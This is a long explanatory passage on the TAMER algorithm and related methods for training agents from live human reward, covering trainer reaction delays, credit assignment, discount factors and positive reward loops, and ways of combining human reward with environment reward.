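Knox and Stone (2008) proposed *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns to predict how much live reward the trainer would give for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without considering later rewards. Because the agent never adds up rewards over time, it has nothing to gain from collecting more of them.

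### A task with its reward removed

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. Knox and Stone remove the reward function and write the result as MDP\R. The agent still observes states and chooses actions, but it learns how well it is doing only from the positive or negative numbers that the trainer occasionally gives.

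They delete it because a reward function determines which policies are best, and they want the trainer alone to decide that. Someone who would rather see the car in Mountain Car rock back and forth in the valley could train it to do so. In their experiments, however, they asked trainers to aim for a high score. They kept to tasks with a predefined performance measure so that they could evaluate their algorithms, according to *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, a web page about the project.

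Bahrpeyma classifies TAMER as reward replacement because the agent maximises predicted live reward instead of a task reward. This is accurate as long as "maximises" refers only to the next reward.

### The argument for a short-sighted agent

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, base the design on two claims about trainers. The first is that people consider a behaviour's long-term effects when they evaluate it, so their signal expresses their full judgement of it. The second is that the signal is delayed only by the time they need to form and communicate that judgement.

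In Mountain Car, for instance, a trainer who knows that the car must build momentum can approve as soon as it reverses up the left-hand slope, even though this takes it away from the goal.

Zhang and colleagues express this in the notation of reinforcement learning. The trainer has a desired policy π_H in mind, and the live reward for taking action a in state s is roughly

H(s, a) ≈ Q^π_H(s, a),

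which is the action's value under that policy. If this holds, the action with the highest live reward is also the best one in the long run. An agent that added up future signals as well would count the same consequences more than once. Knox and Stone's own objection to doing so was that it would be unnecessary computation, because the trainer's scores already define a policy.

The agent's task is then ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to examples with known answers. Each example is a state and an action, and the answer is the live reward the trainer gave. The fitted function is called the human reward model, written Ĥ. Its predictions need not be accurate as long as they put the actions in the right order. If the trainer would give forward thrust 2 and reverse −1, an agent whose model predicts 0.2 and 0.1 still chooses correctly. This helps because a short training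 session rarely provides enough examples to make the predictions accurate.

The model needs the action as an input, or some description of what the action changes. Knox and colleagues also tried predicting live reward from the state alone, and the agent did not learn appreciably. They point out that a trainer would then have to rank every state correctly. When the model includes the action, the trainer only has to make sure the best action scores highest in each state.

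The design places more of the work on the trainer. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, say that it forces the trainer to micromanage, because the model can represent what to do in each situation but not the task's goal. For example, someone training a robot to cross a building has to teach it to turn left at a particular corner. If a locked door later blocks that route, the robot has no knowledge of its destination to help it find another.

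### The algorithm step by step

The program starts with a human reward model, for example one that predicts zero for everything. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Add up the live reward that has arrived since the previous time step, and call the sum h.
2. If h is not zero, compute the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), where s and a are the previous state and action. If h is zero, go to step 4.
3. Adjust the model so that its prediction for s and a moves towards h.
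4. Read the new state.
5. Predict the live reward for every action available in that state, and take the action with the highest prediction.
6. Store the description of the state and the chosen action, wait for the next time step and return to step 1.

Because the program ignores silence, a trainer can't use it to tell the agent that an action was mediocre.

This version assumes that the trainer has time to judge each action separately. In Tetris, the trainer judges one piece's placement while the next piece is falling, but the agent has already chosen where that next piece will go. The agent can therefore repeat a mistake once before the trainer's feedback takes effect. For faster tasks, Knox and Stone spread each reward signal over several recent actions.

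The model in their experiments is linear. It represents each action as a list of numbers, called features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall onto a grid, and completing a row clears it. The agent describes each placement of a piece by how much it would change 22 features of the board, including the height of each column and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them.

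To work through one update, take only two of these features, the change in the number of holes and the change in the height of the tallest column. Suppose their weights are −0.1 and −0.3. The agent places a piece that creates two holes and makes the tallest column one row higher, so the predicted live reward is

(−0.1 × 2) + (−0.3 × 1) = −0.5.

The trainer presses the disapproval key twice. If each press counts as −1, h is −2 and the error is −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5. Each weight then changes by the step size times the error times the feature. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

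holes: −0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.5) × 2 = −0.4
height: −0.3 + 0.1 × (−1.5) × 1 = −0.45

and the prediction for the same placement is now −1.25, halfway from −0.5 to −2. Knox and Stone's agents learned more slowly than this, with step sizes of 0.01 or less.

The update also changes how the agent scores placements it has never tried. Suppose it must next choose between creating two holes without raising the tallest column, and raising that column by one row without creating holes. With the old weights, these options scored −0.2 and −0.3, so the agent would have made the holes. Now they score −0.8 and −0.45, so it raises the column. A single objection changes how the agent scores holes on every board, which helps explain how a trainer can take only a few minutes to teach a game with so many possible positions.

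A programmer can build TAMER by making small changes to Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns the values of actions from environment reward in much the same way as Sophie's Q-learning. Knox and Stone instruct the programmer to set the discount factor to 0, turn off random exploration, replace the environment reward with the human reward h and skip the update when h is 0. They also instruct the programmer to remove the eligibility trace, a decaying record of recent actions that lets one signal affect several of them, and to consider a smaller step size.

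### Exploring without random choices

A reinforcement learning agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so programmers usually make it act at random some of the time. Knox and Stone found that their agents could learn without these random actions. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead. This is how the Tetris agent switched from making holes to raising the column.

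If the trainer is content with a poor action or doesn't know about a better one, the agent gets no signal to change, and Knox and Stone acknowledge that it would then need some other way to explore. They advised their Tetris trainers to get the agent to try something new by disapproving more and approving less until the desired action appeared, then rewarding it heavily.

### Tetris: fast learning and a low ceiling

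Nine people trained Tetris agents, five of them well versed in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. Whoever trained the best agent would win a choice of vodka or dinner. In their instructions, Knox and Stone estimated that a session would take about fifteen minutes and asked trainers not to judge a placement until it was complete. This was sensible because most of Sophie's trainers had rewarded actions before they happened.

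The agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score:

| Method | Peak lines per game | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---:|---:|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |
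| Cross-entropy method | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are policy search methods. They try many versions of a policy and keep the ones that score well, without learning to predict rewards or values. Neither improved in the first hundred games or more, but both eventually played thousands of times better than the TAMER agents.

TAMER's advantage is that the agent has to play fewer games. The saving in total effort is smaller, because the comparison leaves out the trainer's time and the two practice runs each trainer had beforehand. Three games of Tetris also give the trainer many chances to teach. A row has ten cells and a piece fills four, so clearing 66 lines takes at least 165 pieces, and the trainer can judge every one of them.

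The low ceiling could be due to the trainers or to the algorithm. Trainers gave more feedback with each game up to the third and then much less, although the games stayed about the same length. Most had stopped training by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further. They had an incentive to keep improving it, because the prize depended on the total score over ten games.

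Knox and Stone mostly blamed the algorithm. They suspected its small, fixed-size updates, which had also worked badly for other learners in Tetris. Another possibility was that a linear model could represent an excellent policy but could not predict a trainer's rewards well enough to find it. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* supports their view by describing a later, improved version of the agent that scored "anecdotally five to ten times" higher, though this would still be only a few hundred lines per game.

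The average scores after the third game are hard to interpret. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which added about 90 lines to the nine-trainer average for that game. Knox and Stone report that TAMER, unlike other Tetris programs that learn to predict values, clearly did not get worse with further training. Their evidence came from training by one of the researchers, because the other trainers usually stopped once the agent was good enough.

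### Mountain Car: good and bad trainers

Tetris is difficult for programs that learn by predicting values, so TAMER had weak competition among programs of its own kind. Mountain Car was a harder test because Sarsa does well on it. Knox and Stone gave Sarsa the same features as TAMER and tuned one version, Sarsa-3, for the best total score over the first three attempts and another, Sarsa-20, for the best over the first twenty. The tuning took fifty or more rounds of adjustment, and the results leave out the practice this involved.

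The nineteen trainers' first runs counted as practice, and the results combine their second and third. On average, the TAMER agents did better than Sarsa-3 throughout and better than Sarsa-20 for the first five attempts, after which they were about level with Sarsa-20. Over the whole run, they also spent less time reaching the goal than either Sarsa agent.

Results varied widely between trainers around this average. Agents trained by the best five people consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone chose these groups by their results over all three runs, so some of the gap between them must be luck. Programming knowledge doesn't seem to explain the rest. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, although four people are too few to establish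 much.

Some of the trainers, students and researchers in artificial intelligence, were also told to drive the car themselves with the keyboard until they had a clear idea of the fastest route, so they knew when reversing would help before they had to judge it. This is a reasonable way to test whether TAMER can use a trainer's knowledge, but it makes the test easier than one in which trainers are still working out the task.

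### A fixed standard and a far-sighted trainer

By 2013 TAMER had worked on a physical robot and in five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and a small version of robot soccer. Knox and colleagues noted that no other method of learning from live reward had worked in more than two tasks. Later researchers mostly accepted that live reward is a judgement of behaviour, but objected to two assumptions about the person giving it.

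TAMER's model takes only the state and the action as input, so it assumes that the trainer's score doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. Zhang and colleagues call this a policy-independent model of feedback. Knox and Stone themselves doubted this assumption because they suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves.

Their remedy was a learning method that gives more weight to recent examples. Each update moves the prediction towards the latest signal, so the effect of old signals fades. This works if the trainer's standard changes slowly, but when a trainer becomes harder to impress, approval can lower the prediction for a good action. Suppose the model predicts 2 for an action, and the trainer, now used to seeing it, approves with a single press. The error is 1 − 2 = −1, so the program lowers its prediction. If another action has a prediction only slightly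 below 2, the agent may switch to it. MacGlashan and colleagues later blamed this kind of update when a TAMER robot forgot behaviours it had learned.

More recent designs still have to allow for changes in the trainer's standards. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts live reward into comparisons between pieces of behaviour that the trainer scored close together in time, so the program doesn't compare scores from different stages of training.

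The other assumption is that the trainer looks ahead. The two experiments could not test this separately from the rest of the method, and their tasks favoured it. Someone who has played Tetris knows that holes cause trouble later, and some of the Mountain Car trainers had practised driving the car. Knox and Stone expected that TAMER might need changes for tasks where the trainer can't see all of the agent's behaviour or where the results of that behaviour appear late.

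A short-sighted trainer would be a serious problem for a short-sighted agent. If the trainer approved whenever the car moved towards the goal and disapproved whenever it moved away, the agent would learn to drive forward until the slope stopped it and would never build up enough momentum to reach the top. Sarsa could eventually correct this mistake because it loses a point for every step. A TAMER agent never receives that score, so only the trainer can correct the mistake.

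Knox and Stone later compared discount factors directly and found that agents that heavily discounted future reward did best in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. This supports the design, but not necessarily the claim that trainers look ahead, because Knox and Stone tested a different explanation, people's bias towards approval.

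## Reaction delay and which actions get the credit

In a fast task such as Mountain Car, where the agent acts every 150 milliseconds, TAMER has to estimate the delay in the trainer's feedback to identify which action the trainer was judging.

### How long people take to respond

Knox and Stone drew on a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, who timed people while they searched for an item in a display or in a set they had memorised. *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) gives the average times as 540 to 1,094 milliseconds, depending on the task. Adding items to the display delayed even the quickest responses, while adding items to the memorised set hardly changed the quickest responses but made the slow ones slower and more common. So both the average delay and the range of likely delays depend on what a person has to decide.

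Hockley's data also supported Knox and Stone's assumption that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. They gave shorter delays zero probability in every distribution they used.

These times are only a rough guide to how quickly trainers respond. Hockley's participants answered a simple question that had a correct answer, whereas a trainer has to notice what the agent did and decide whether it was good. That could take longer, although the dog owners Browne filmed praised their dogs after 0.62 seconds on average, which is within Hockley's range. Trainers can also respond in less than 0.2 seconds if they anticipate what the agent will do. If the car has been reversing steadily up the slope, the trainer can time the press for the moment the car reaches the right height.

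### Dividing a signal among recent actions

Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to a single action, but that the program can't tell which one. They therefore give each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. Suppose the signal arrives at time 0 and the program counts backwards from there, so that step i began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago. If f is the delay distribution, the credit for that step is

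cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

which is the area under the curve between those two times. The shares add up to 1.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, meaning that every delay in that range is equally likely and no other delay is possible. The range is 0.4 seconds long, so a step's credit is the time it spends inside the range divided by 0.4. If the trainer presses just as a step ends, the shares are:

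| Step | Time before the press | Time inside the range | Credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | 0 s | 0 |
| Second back | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third back | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth back | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

If the trainer had pressed 50 milliseconds later, the same three steps would have received 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The program drops older steps from memory once their probability is close to zero.

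Knox and Stone admitted that a reward signal will sometimes refer to more than one action. They expected this to do little harm because the program spreads the credit over recent events anyway.

### One pooled error or several separate ones

One way to use these shares is to multiply the features of each step by its credit and add the results, as Knox and Stone's program does. The program then makes one prediction from the sum and compares it with the signal. In a linear model, this prediction is the average of the predictions for the individual steps, weighted by credit.

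Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network that learns from screen images, and they also changed how the program uses credit. Every action in the credit window becomes a separate training example with the full signal as its label. The program tries to minimise

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where h is the signal, Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted live reward for that action and w is the action's credit, calculated with the same integral.

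The steps with credits of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 illustrate the difference. Suppose the car reversed in the two older steps and then switched to forward thrust. The model already predicts +1 for each reversing step and −1 for going forward, and it can adjust each prediction independently. The trainer approves of the reversing with a press worth +1.

The pooled prediction is (0.25 × −1) + (0.375 × 1) + (0.375 × 1) = 0.5, so the error is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for going forward rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25, from −1 to −0.9875, and the two predictions for reversing rise to about 1.02. With separate errors, the predictions for reversing are already correct and stay at 1. The prediction for going forward is wrong by 2, so it rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.25 (leaving out a constant factor of 2 from differentiating the square), to −0.95, which is four times as far in the wrong direction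 as with the pooled error.

If this happens repeatedly, separate errors pull each action's prediction towards the weighted average of all the signals whose windows included that action. An action that often follows a good one is therefore credited with praise meant for the good one. The pooled comparison fits Knox and Stone's assumption better. If the trainer meant the signal for the second step back with probability 0.25 and for each of the other two with probability 0.375, the average signal equals the pooled prediction.

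But pooling can hide mistakes. Suppose the model predicts 4 for going forward and 0 for each reversing step. The pooled prediction is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which matches the signal, so the program changes nothing even though every prediction is wrong. It can correct them only when those actions appear in other combinations. If the program calculated a separate error for each step, it would immediately lower the 4 and raise the zeros.

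Warnell and colleagues compared Deep TAMER with the original linear version, but they also changed the model and the training procedure, so the experiment can't show which use of credit is better. Computing a separate error for each pair of an action and a signal does have a practical advantage for a neural network, because the program can store each pair as a training example and reuse it later.

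Knox and colleagues used another method on Nexi, a wheeled robot. Their program splits the signal itself among the actions and adds each share to that action's label. In the Mountain Car example, one approving press would add 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 to the labels of the three steps, and a second press at the same moment would double those amounts. The more often the agent acts, the smaller each share becomes. If it chose an action every 33 milliseconds and the delay were uniform from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, a press worth +1 would add only about 0.055 to each label.

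### The delays that designers have assumed

Some programs use a fixed delay instead of a distribution. In COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues matched each signal to the action six steps earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used a delay of one step in Deep COACH, which trains a neural network in the video game Minecraft. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), trainers rated an agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer over a scale, so the program only had to shift the whole record of ratings back by a constant amount.

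| System and task | Assumed delay | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, illustration | Gamma(2.0, 0.28) | Example only |
| TAMER, Mountain Car | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.6 s | Designers' choice, informed by Hockley's data |
| TAMER, the robot Nexi | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.8 s | Carried over from earlier TAMER work |
| TAMER, MacGlashan and colleagues' robot | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.8 s | Carried over from earlier TAMER work |
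| Deep TAMER, Atari Bowling | Uniform, 0.2 to 4 s | Designers' choice |
| Deep TAMER, Minecraft | Uniform, 0.2 to 2 s | Informal tuning |
| COACH, robot | Fixed, 6 steps of 33 ms (0.198 s) | Designers' choice |
| Deep COACH, Minecraft | Fixed, 1 step (about 1 s) | Informal tuning |
| GUIDE, Bowling | Fixed, 2 s | Designers' trials on themselves |
| GUIDE, two maze games | Fixed, 1 s | Designers' trials on themselves |

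The gamma distribution rises quickly and has a long tail, much like real response times. With these settings, it peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds. But about 16% of the probability falls below 0.2 seconds, so a designer would have to shift or truncate the distribution to match Knox and Stone's minimum delay.

Deep TAMER's window is by far the widest. The Bowling game ran at about 20 frames per second, so the 3.8-second window covers about 76 frames and each gets 1.3% of the credit. A uniform delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds would cover 12 frames. Warnell and colleagues don't give a measurement to justify a window this long. It may suit bowling, where a trainer might wait for the ball to reach the pins before judging the throw.

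COACH has the opposite problem. Its fixed delay of six steps is at the bottom of the typical range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If a trainer takes half a second to react, the action they meant is 15 steps back, nine steps earlier than the one COACH selects. COACH partly compensates with an eligibility trace, which for ordinary signals gives the intended action 63% as much weight as the one six steps back.

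Arumugam and colleagues contradict themselves about the length of a step. They describe one step as just over a second, but they report in a footnote that they slowed Minecraft to four actions a second, which would make the delay a quarter of a second. The longer figure seems more likely because they report 10 to 15 minutes of training, and one of their tasks lasted 500 steps, which would take only about two minutes at four steps a second. The GUIDE paper has a similar discrepancy. It describes a single delay for all its studies but then gives two seconds for Bowling and one second for the other tasks.

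Very little of this is based on measurement. The 0.2-second minimum has the best support, but it comes from people searching for items rather than training agents. Zhang and colleagues at least checked their delays in the tasks they planned to use, by looking for the shift that best matched their own ratings to the actions they meant to rate. Their 50 trainers were new to the tasks and the algorithm, so they may have needed longer.

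Agents have learned with delays ranging from a fifth of a second to four seconds, probably in part because fast agents often repeat the same action. If the car reverses for a full second, it makes the same choice six or seven times in similar situations, and it hardly matters which of them gets the credit. Errors in assigning credit matter most just after the agent changes actions. Knox and colleagues made such changes rarer by having Nexi repeat its previous action whenever several actions had the same predicted reward.

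### Signals that come early, late or close together

Every method in the table gives credit only to actions that came before the signal. A better delay distribution therefore can't help when a trainer rewards an action they want the agent to take next, as most of Sophie's trainers did. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a trainer correctly anticipates an action and gives the signal within 0.2 seconds of its start.

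Trainers can also delay feedback on purpose. A trainer may see the agent make a doubtful move, wait to see how it turns out, and object two seconds later. With a window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the blame goes to later actions and none of it to the doubtful move. People who supervise an agent and can take control of it also wait like this. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) allowed for this by asking the person afterwards how long the delay had been.

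A wider window catches late signals but makes them more likely to overlap. Suppose each signal applies to actions taken 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier. The agent turns left at time 0, and the trainer objects at 0.8 seconds. The agent turns right at 1 second, and the trainer approves at 1.8 seconds. The objection applies only to the left turn, but the approval applies equally to both turns. With separate errors, the left turn has one label of −1 and one of +1, so the objection has no lasting effect. When Arumugam and colleagues ran Deep TAMER with this window, overlapping signals left the agent looping between left and right turns.

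The windows overlapped even more in Warnell and colleagues' Bowling sessions. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 frames (1.25 seconds), so a typical frame fell inside the windows of three signals. The agents still learned to play well, perhaps because many frames between signals showed only the ball rolling, when the choice of action often made no difference.

No single window suits every trainer, because people react at different speeds. If a trainer always responds after 0.7 seconds, the Mountain Car window always misses the intended action, while Deep TAMER's window always includes it but gives it very little weight. None of the designs in the table adjusts the delay to the trainer. Arumugam and colleagues describe the right value as specific to the trainer and the task, but they report one value for both of their trainers.

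The GUIDE experiment offers some evidence that these differences matter. Before training, each participant took a reflex test, clicking as soon as the screen changed from yellow to green. People with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in a fast game of hide-and-seek. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quick responses matched the agent's actions better. This is plausible, since the program shifted everyone's ratings by the same one second, but people with quick reflexes may also be better at following a fast game. The researchers compared six cognitive tests with three tasks, so an isolated link could also be due to chance. They could have investigated further by setting each person's delay according to that person's reaction time.

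### Slowing the agent down

A designer can also make the credit problem easier by giving the trainer more time. Knox and Stone point out that this is technically simple in a simulation, though it may change the nature of the task. It may be impossible with a physical machine such as a helicopter.

Nexi was slow enough, but it added a delay of its own because it needed time to speed up whenever it changed its action. For a moment after the program began a turn, the trainer still saw the old movement, and feedback on that movement could be credited to the turn. Knox and colleagues made each turn last 2.5 seconds and every other action 1.5 seconds, so that the trainer could see each action for long enough to judge it. As a result, Nexi can't switch actions before that time is up. Another source of confusion was that the robot sometimes lost track of the object it was supposed to react to. More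 sessions failed because the trainer didn't realise this had happened, until the researchers added an alarm.

Peng and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a slow agent without always paying for it. They built a virtual dog that moves quickly when it is confident and slowly when it is unsure. People trained it to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" by rewarding and punishing it. The program keeps a probability for each task the trainer might have in mind, and from these it works out the probability p that each possible move is the best one. It then measures its uncertainty as the entropy

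H = −Σ p ln p,

which is 0 when the program is certain and about 0.69 when it is torn between two equally likely moves. The time per step, in seconds, is

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

When the dog is certain of its next move, it takes a step about every 0.51 seconds. A step takes 0.72 seconds when the dog gives one move a 90% probability and another 10%, and 1.81 seconds when two moves are equally likely. The researchers chose this S-shaped formula after testing three alternatives with 45 people. A version that switched abruptly between the fastest and slowest speeds took the most time to train, and fewer people succeeded with a version in which the time rose linearly with uncertainty.

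In the main experiment, 60 people recruited online trained dogs in three small simulated houses. Some dogs always took 0.5 seconds per step, some always took 2 seconds, and the rest adapted their speed. Training succeeded about equally often with all three types. The adaptive dog learned in significantly less time than the slow dog and in a similar number of steps. It needed significantly fewer steps than the fast dog. It also learned sooner than the fast dog in one of the houses, but their learning times did not differ significantly overall.

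Trainers also gave feedback on a larger share of the adaptive dog's steps when it moved slowly, which is when the program had the most to learn. One participant explained that "it gives me time to decide whether to reward or punish". Trainers gave even more feedback when they were told why the dog changed speed, but the dog didn't learn noticeably faster.

Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to trainers having more time to think. Better timing may also have contributed. The fast dog's half-second steps were shorter than even the lowest average response time in Hockley's study, so trainers must often have reacted after the next step had begun. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, or rule out the simpler one that a slow dog makes fewer mistakes while the trainer decides.

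Despite the adaptive dog's results, most trainers preferred the dog that moved at a constant speed. Of the 86.7% who expressed a preference, 73% chose it, because they found it easier to predict or control.

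## Endless loops and the mixing of human with environment reward, 2010 to 2015

After a program matches signals to actions, its designer must also decide how much weight to give future live reward. TAMER gives it none, while Sophie and Cobot give it some. Between 2010 and 2015, Knox and Stone studied the effects of giving it more weight, and how to combine live reward with the environment reward that TAMER ignores.

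### Why an agent may avoid the goal

Suppose an agent can walk in a circle, and the trainer's approval along the way slightly outweighs the disapproval, so that the human reward model predicts an average of 0.1 per step. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the attempt. An agent that circles forever can expect

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, the loop is worth 10, so the agent does better by circling than by finishing. With γ at 0.9, the loop is worth 1, the same as the goal, and at Sophie's 0.75 it is worth only 0.4. If γ is 1, the loop's value is infinite, and no finite reward for reaching the goal can match it.

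*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) called such a loop a positive circuit. A programmer can prevent it by giving negative reward at every step, as Mountain Car does, but human trainers rarely do this. Sophie's trainers had mostly given positive reward, and Knox and Stone found the same in records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the remaining trainer gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward overall even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

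Earlier researchers seem to have avoided the problem without identifying it. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found that researchers using live reward had mostly chosen values between 0.7 and 0.9. They had to get some of these values from the researchers by email.

### Testing different discount factors

Knox and Stone first reused the feedback from their nineteen Mountain Car trainers. They built a fixed human reward model from each person's feedback and had a version of Sarsa learn from its predictions, with fifteen discount factors. Each agent made 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the goal.

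All nineteen agents ended up never reaching the goal with γ at 1, as did eighteen with γ at 0.99. The researchers watched five of the agents with γ at 1, and each kept driving through roughly the same loop. For every trainer, the agent collected more predicted reward per attempt with γ at 1 than with γ at 0, so the algorithm was doing what it had been set to do, even though the trainers didn't want this behavior.

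However, these trainers had given feedback to myopic learners and might have rewarded a far-sighted agent differently. So in a second experiment, people trained agents that already used the discount factor being tested. The results cover 42 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They taught a cartoon robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. The robot moved about every 0.8 seconds, and training stopped after it had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

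The agents did worse as the discount factor γ rose from 0 to 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Significantly more agents reached the water all five times with γ at 0 than at 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but each group had only seven to ten people, which may have been too few to detect a moderate difference.

Trainers tried to adapt. Everyone who trained a myopic learner gave more positive than negative reward, but most trainers with γ at 0.99 or 1 did the opposite. One trainer with γ at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 human reward models contained at least one positive circuit, as did half of the models from trainers who gave mostly negative reward.

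A designer could shift all live reward below zero, so that circling always lowers the agent's total reward. Knox and Stone rejected this because the agent would then try to end the attempt by any means. If there were a pit on the way to the water, the agent might fall into it because the pit was closer.

### Starting again at the goal

Ending the task at the goal causes much of the trouble, because an agent that reaches the goal gives up all the approval it could have collected afterwards. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) distinguishes episodic tasks, which consist of separate attempts, from continuing tasks, which go on indefinitely. The maze becomes a continuing task if the program treats the move from the goal back to the start as an ordinary step and counts the reward that follows.

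Suppose every move earns 0.1, and reaching the goal on the nineteenth move earns an extra 1. With γ at 0.99, circling forever is worth 10. Going to the goal is worth about 2.6 if the attempt ends there, but about 14.8 if the agent starts again each time. When the agent starts again, a trainer who approves of every move a little adds the same amount to the value of every policy, which gives circling no advantage.

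The researchers repeated the maze experiment in this form, and the final results included 107 people. Agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 now learned about equally well, and those with 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Agents can therefore learn by trying to accumulate live reward over time, at least in a small maze.

The far-sighted agents in these maze experiments used an algorithm called VI-TAMER. It learns a human reward model as TAMER does, but plans ahead with a standard method called value iteration. For every state s in the maze, it repeatedly computes

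V(s) ← the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a,

where Ĥ is the predicted live reward and s′ is the square that the action leads to. The program updates all 30 squares about 40 times between moves, so new feedback quickly affects its plans. It then takes the action with the highest value in the same formula. With γ at 0, this is just TAMER's rule.

Agents that planned further ahead did better when the maze changed. Knox and Stone had earlier pointed out that a locked door could stop a TAMER agent because it had no goal, and they now tested a similar case by blocking the best route two squares before the water. Of the successfully trained agents, 9 of 19 with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 still found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. In another test, 18 of the 19 agents with γ at 0.99 reached the water from all ten squares off the best route.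 Agents with lower discount factors did so less often, although they may have had less experience of those squares.

VI-TAMER has to know where every action leads and have time to update every state. In larger tasks, programs usually concentrate on states near the agent, so Knox and Stone tested a version that planned up to 40 moves ahead from the agent's current square. It took an average of 272 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that positive reward was again responsible. All values start at zero, and approval raises the values of squares near the agent, so the agent prefers familiar squares to ones it has never visited and stays away from those where the trainer could reward it for getting close to the water.

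In a final experiment, the maze contained a pit closer to the start than the water. VI-TAMER again did much better when the task continued after the goal. When the task ended at the goal, the agent that planned only from its current square did better than VI-TAMER, probably because that agent was worse at finding positive circuits.

Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical use and, for research, far-sighted learning in continuing tasks. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) write in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that a far-sighted agent is easier to train, if it works, but harder to design.

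### Eight ways to combine a trainer with Sarsa

Environment reward defines the task correctly but often gives little information about individual actions, while live human reward gives more but contains mistakes. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get the benefits of both. They took models of human reward from two finished Mountain Car sessions, one by a typical trainer and one by the best of the nineteen trainers, and tested eight ways of using each model to help Sarsa learn from environment reward. Each run lasted 500 attempts.

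| Use of the predicted live reward | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|
| Add it to the estimated action values, but only when choosing an action | Best with both models |
| Sometimes let the TAMER agent choose the action | Second best |
| Add it to the environment reward | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Add it to the action values when choosing and when learning | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Use it to set the initial action values | Small, inconsistent gain |
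| Give a bonus for moving to states with higher predictions | Little effect |
| Add "do what TAMER would do" as an extra action | Better with the best trainer's model, worse with the typical one |
| Add it as another input to the value estimate | Worse than Sarsa alone |

In the first three methods, the trainer's influence faded by 2% after each attempt. The most successful methods ended with better policies than Sarsa learned on its own, even when Sarsa had twice as many attempts.

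These results depend on the initial action values. Sarsa alone did best when they were all zero, which is optimistic in a task where every step loses a point. But if the trainer's model steers the car towards good actions, their values fall as the car tries them, while the untried bad actions stay at zero and so appear better. Knox and Stone got better results by starting at about −120, roughly the score of a good attempt, so good actions rose in value when the car tried them.

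### Biasing the choice or changing the reward

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four best methods in Mountain Car and in a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The two that affected only the choice of action, action biasing and control sharing, did best in both tasks. Adding predicted human reward to the environment reward made no significant difference in the pole task. They concluded that methods work better when they affect the choice of action more directly and interfere less with learning the action values.

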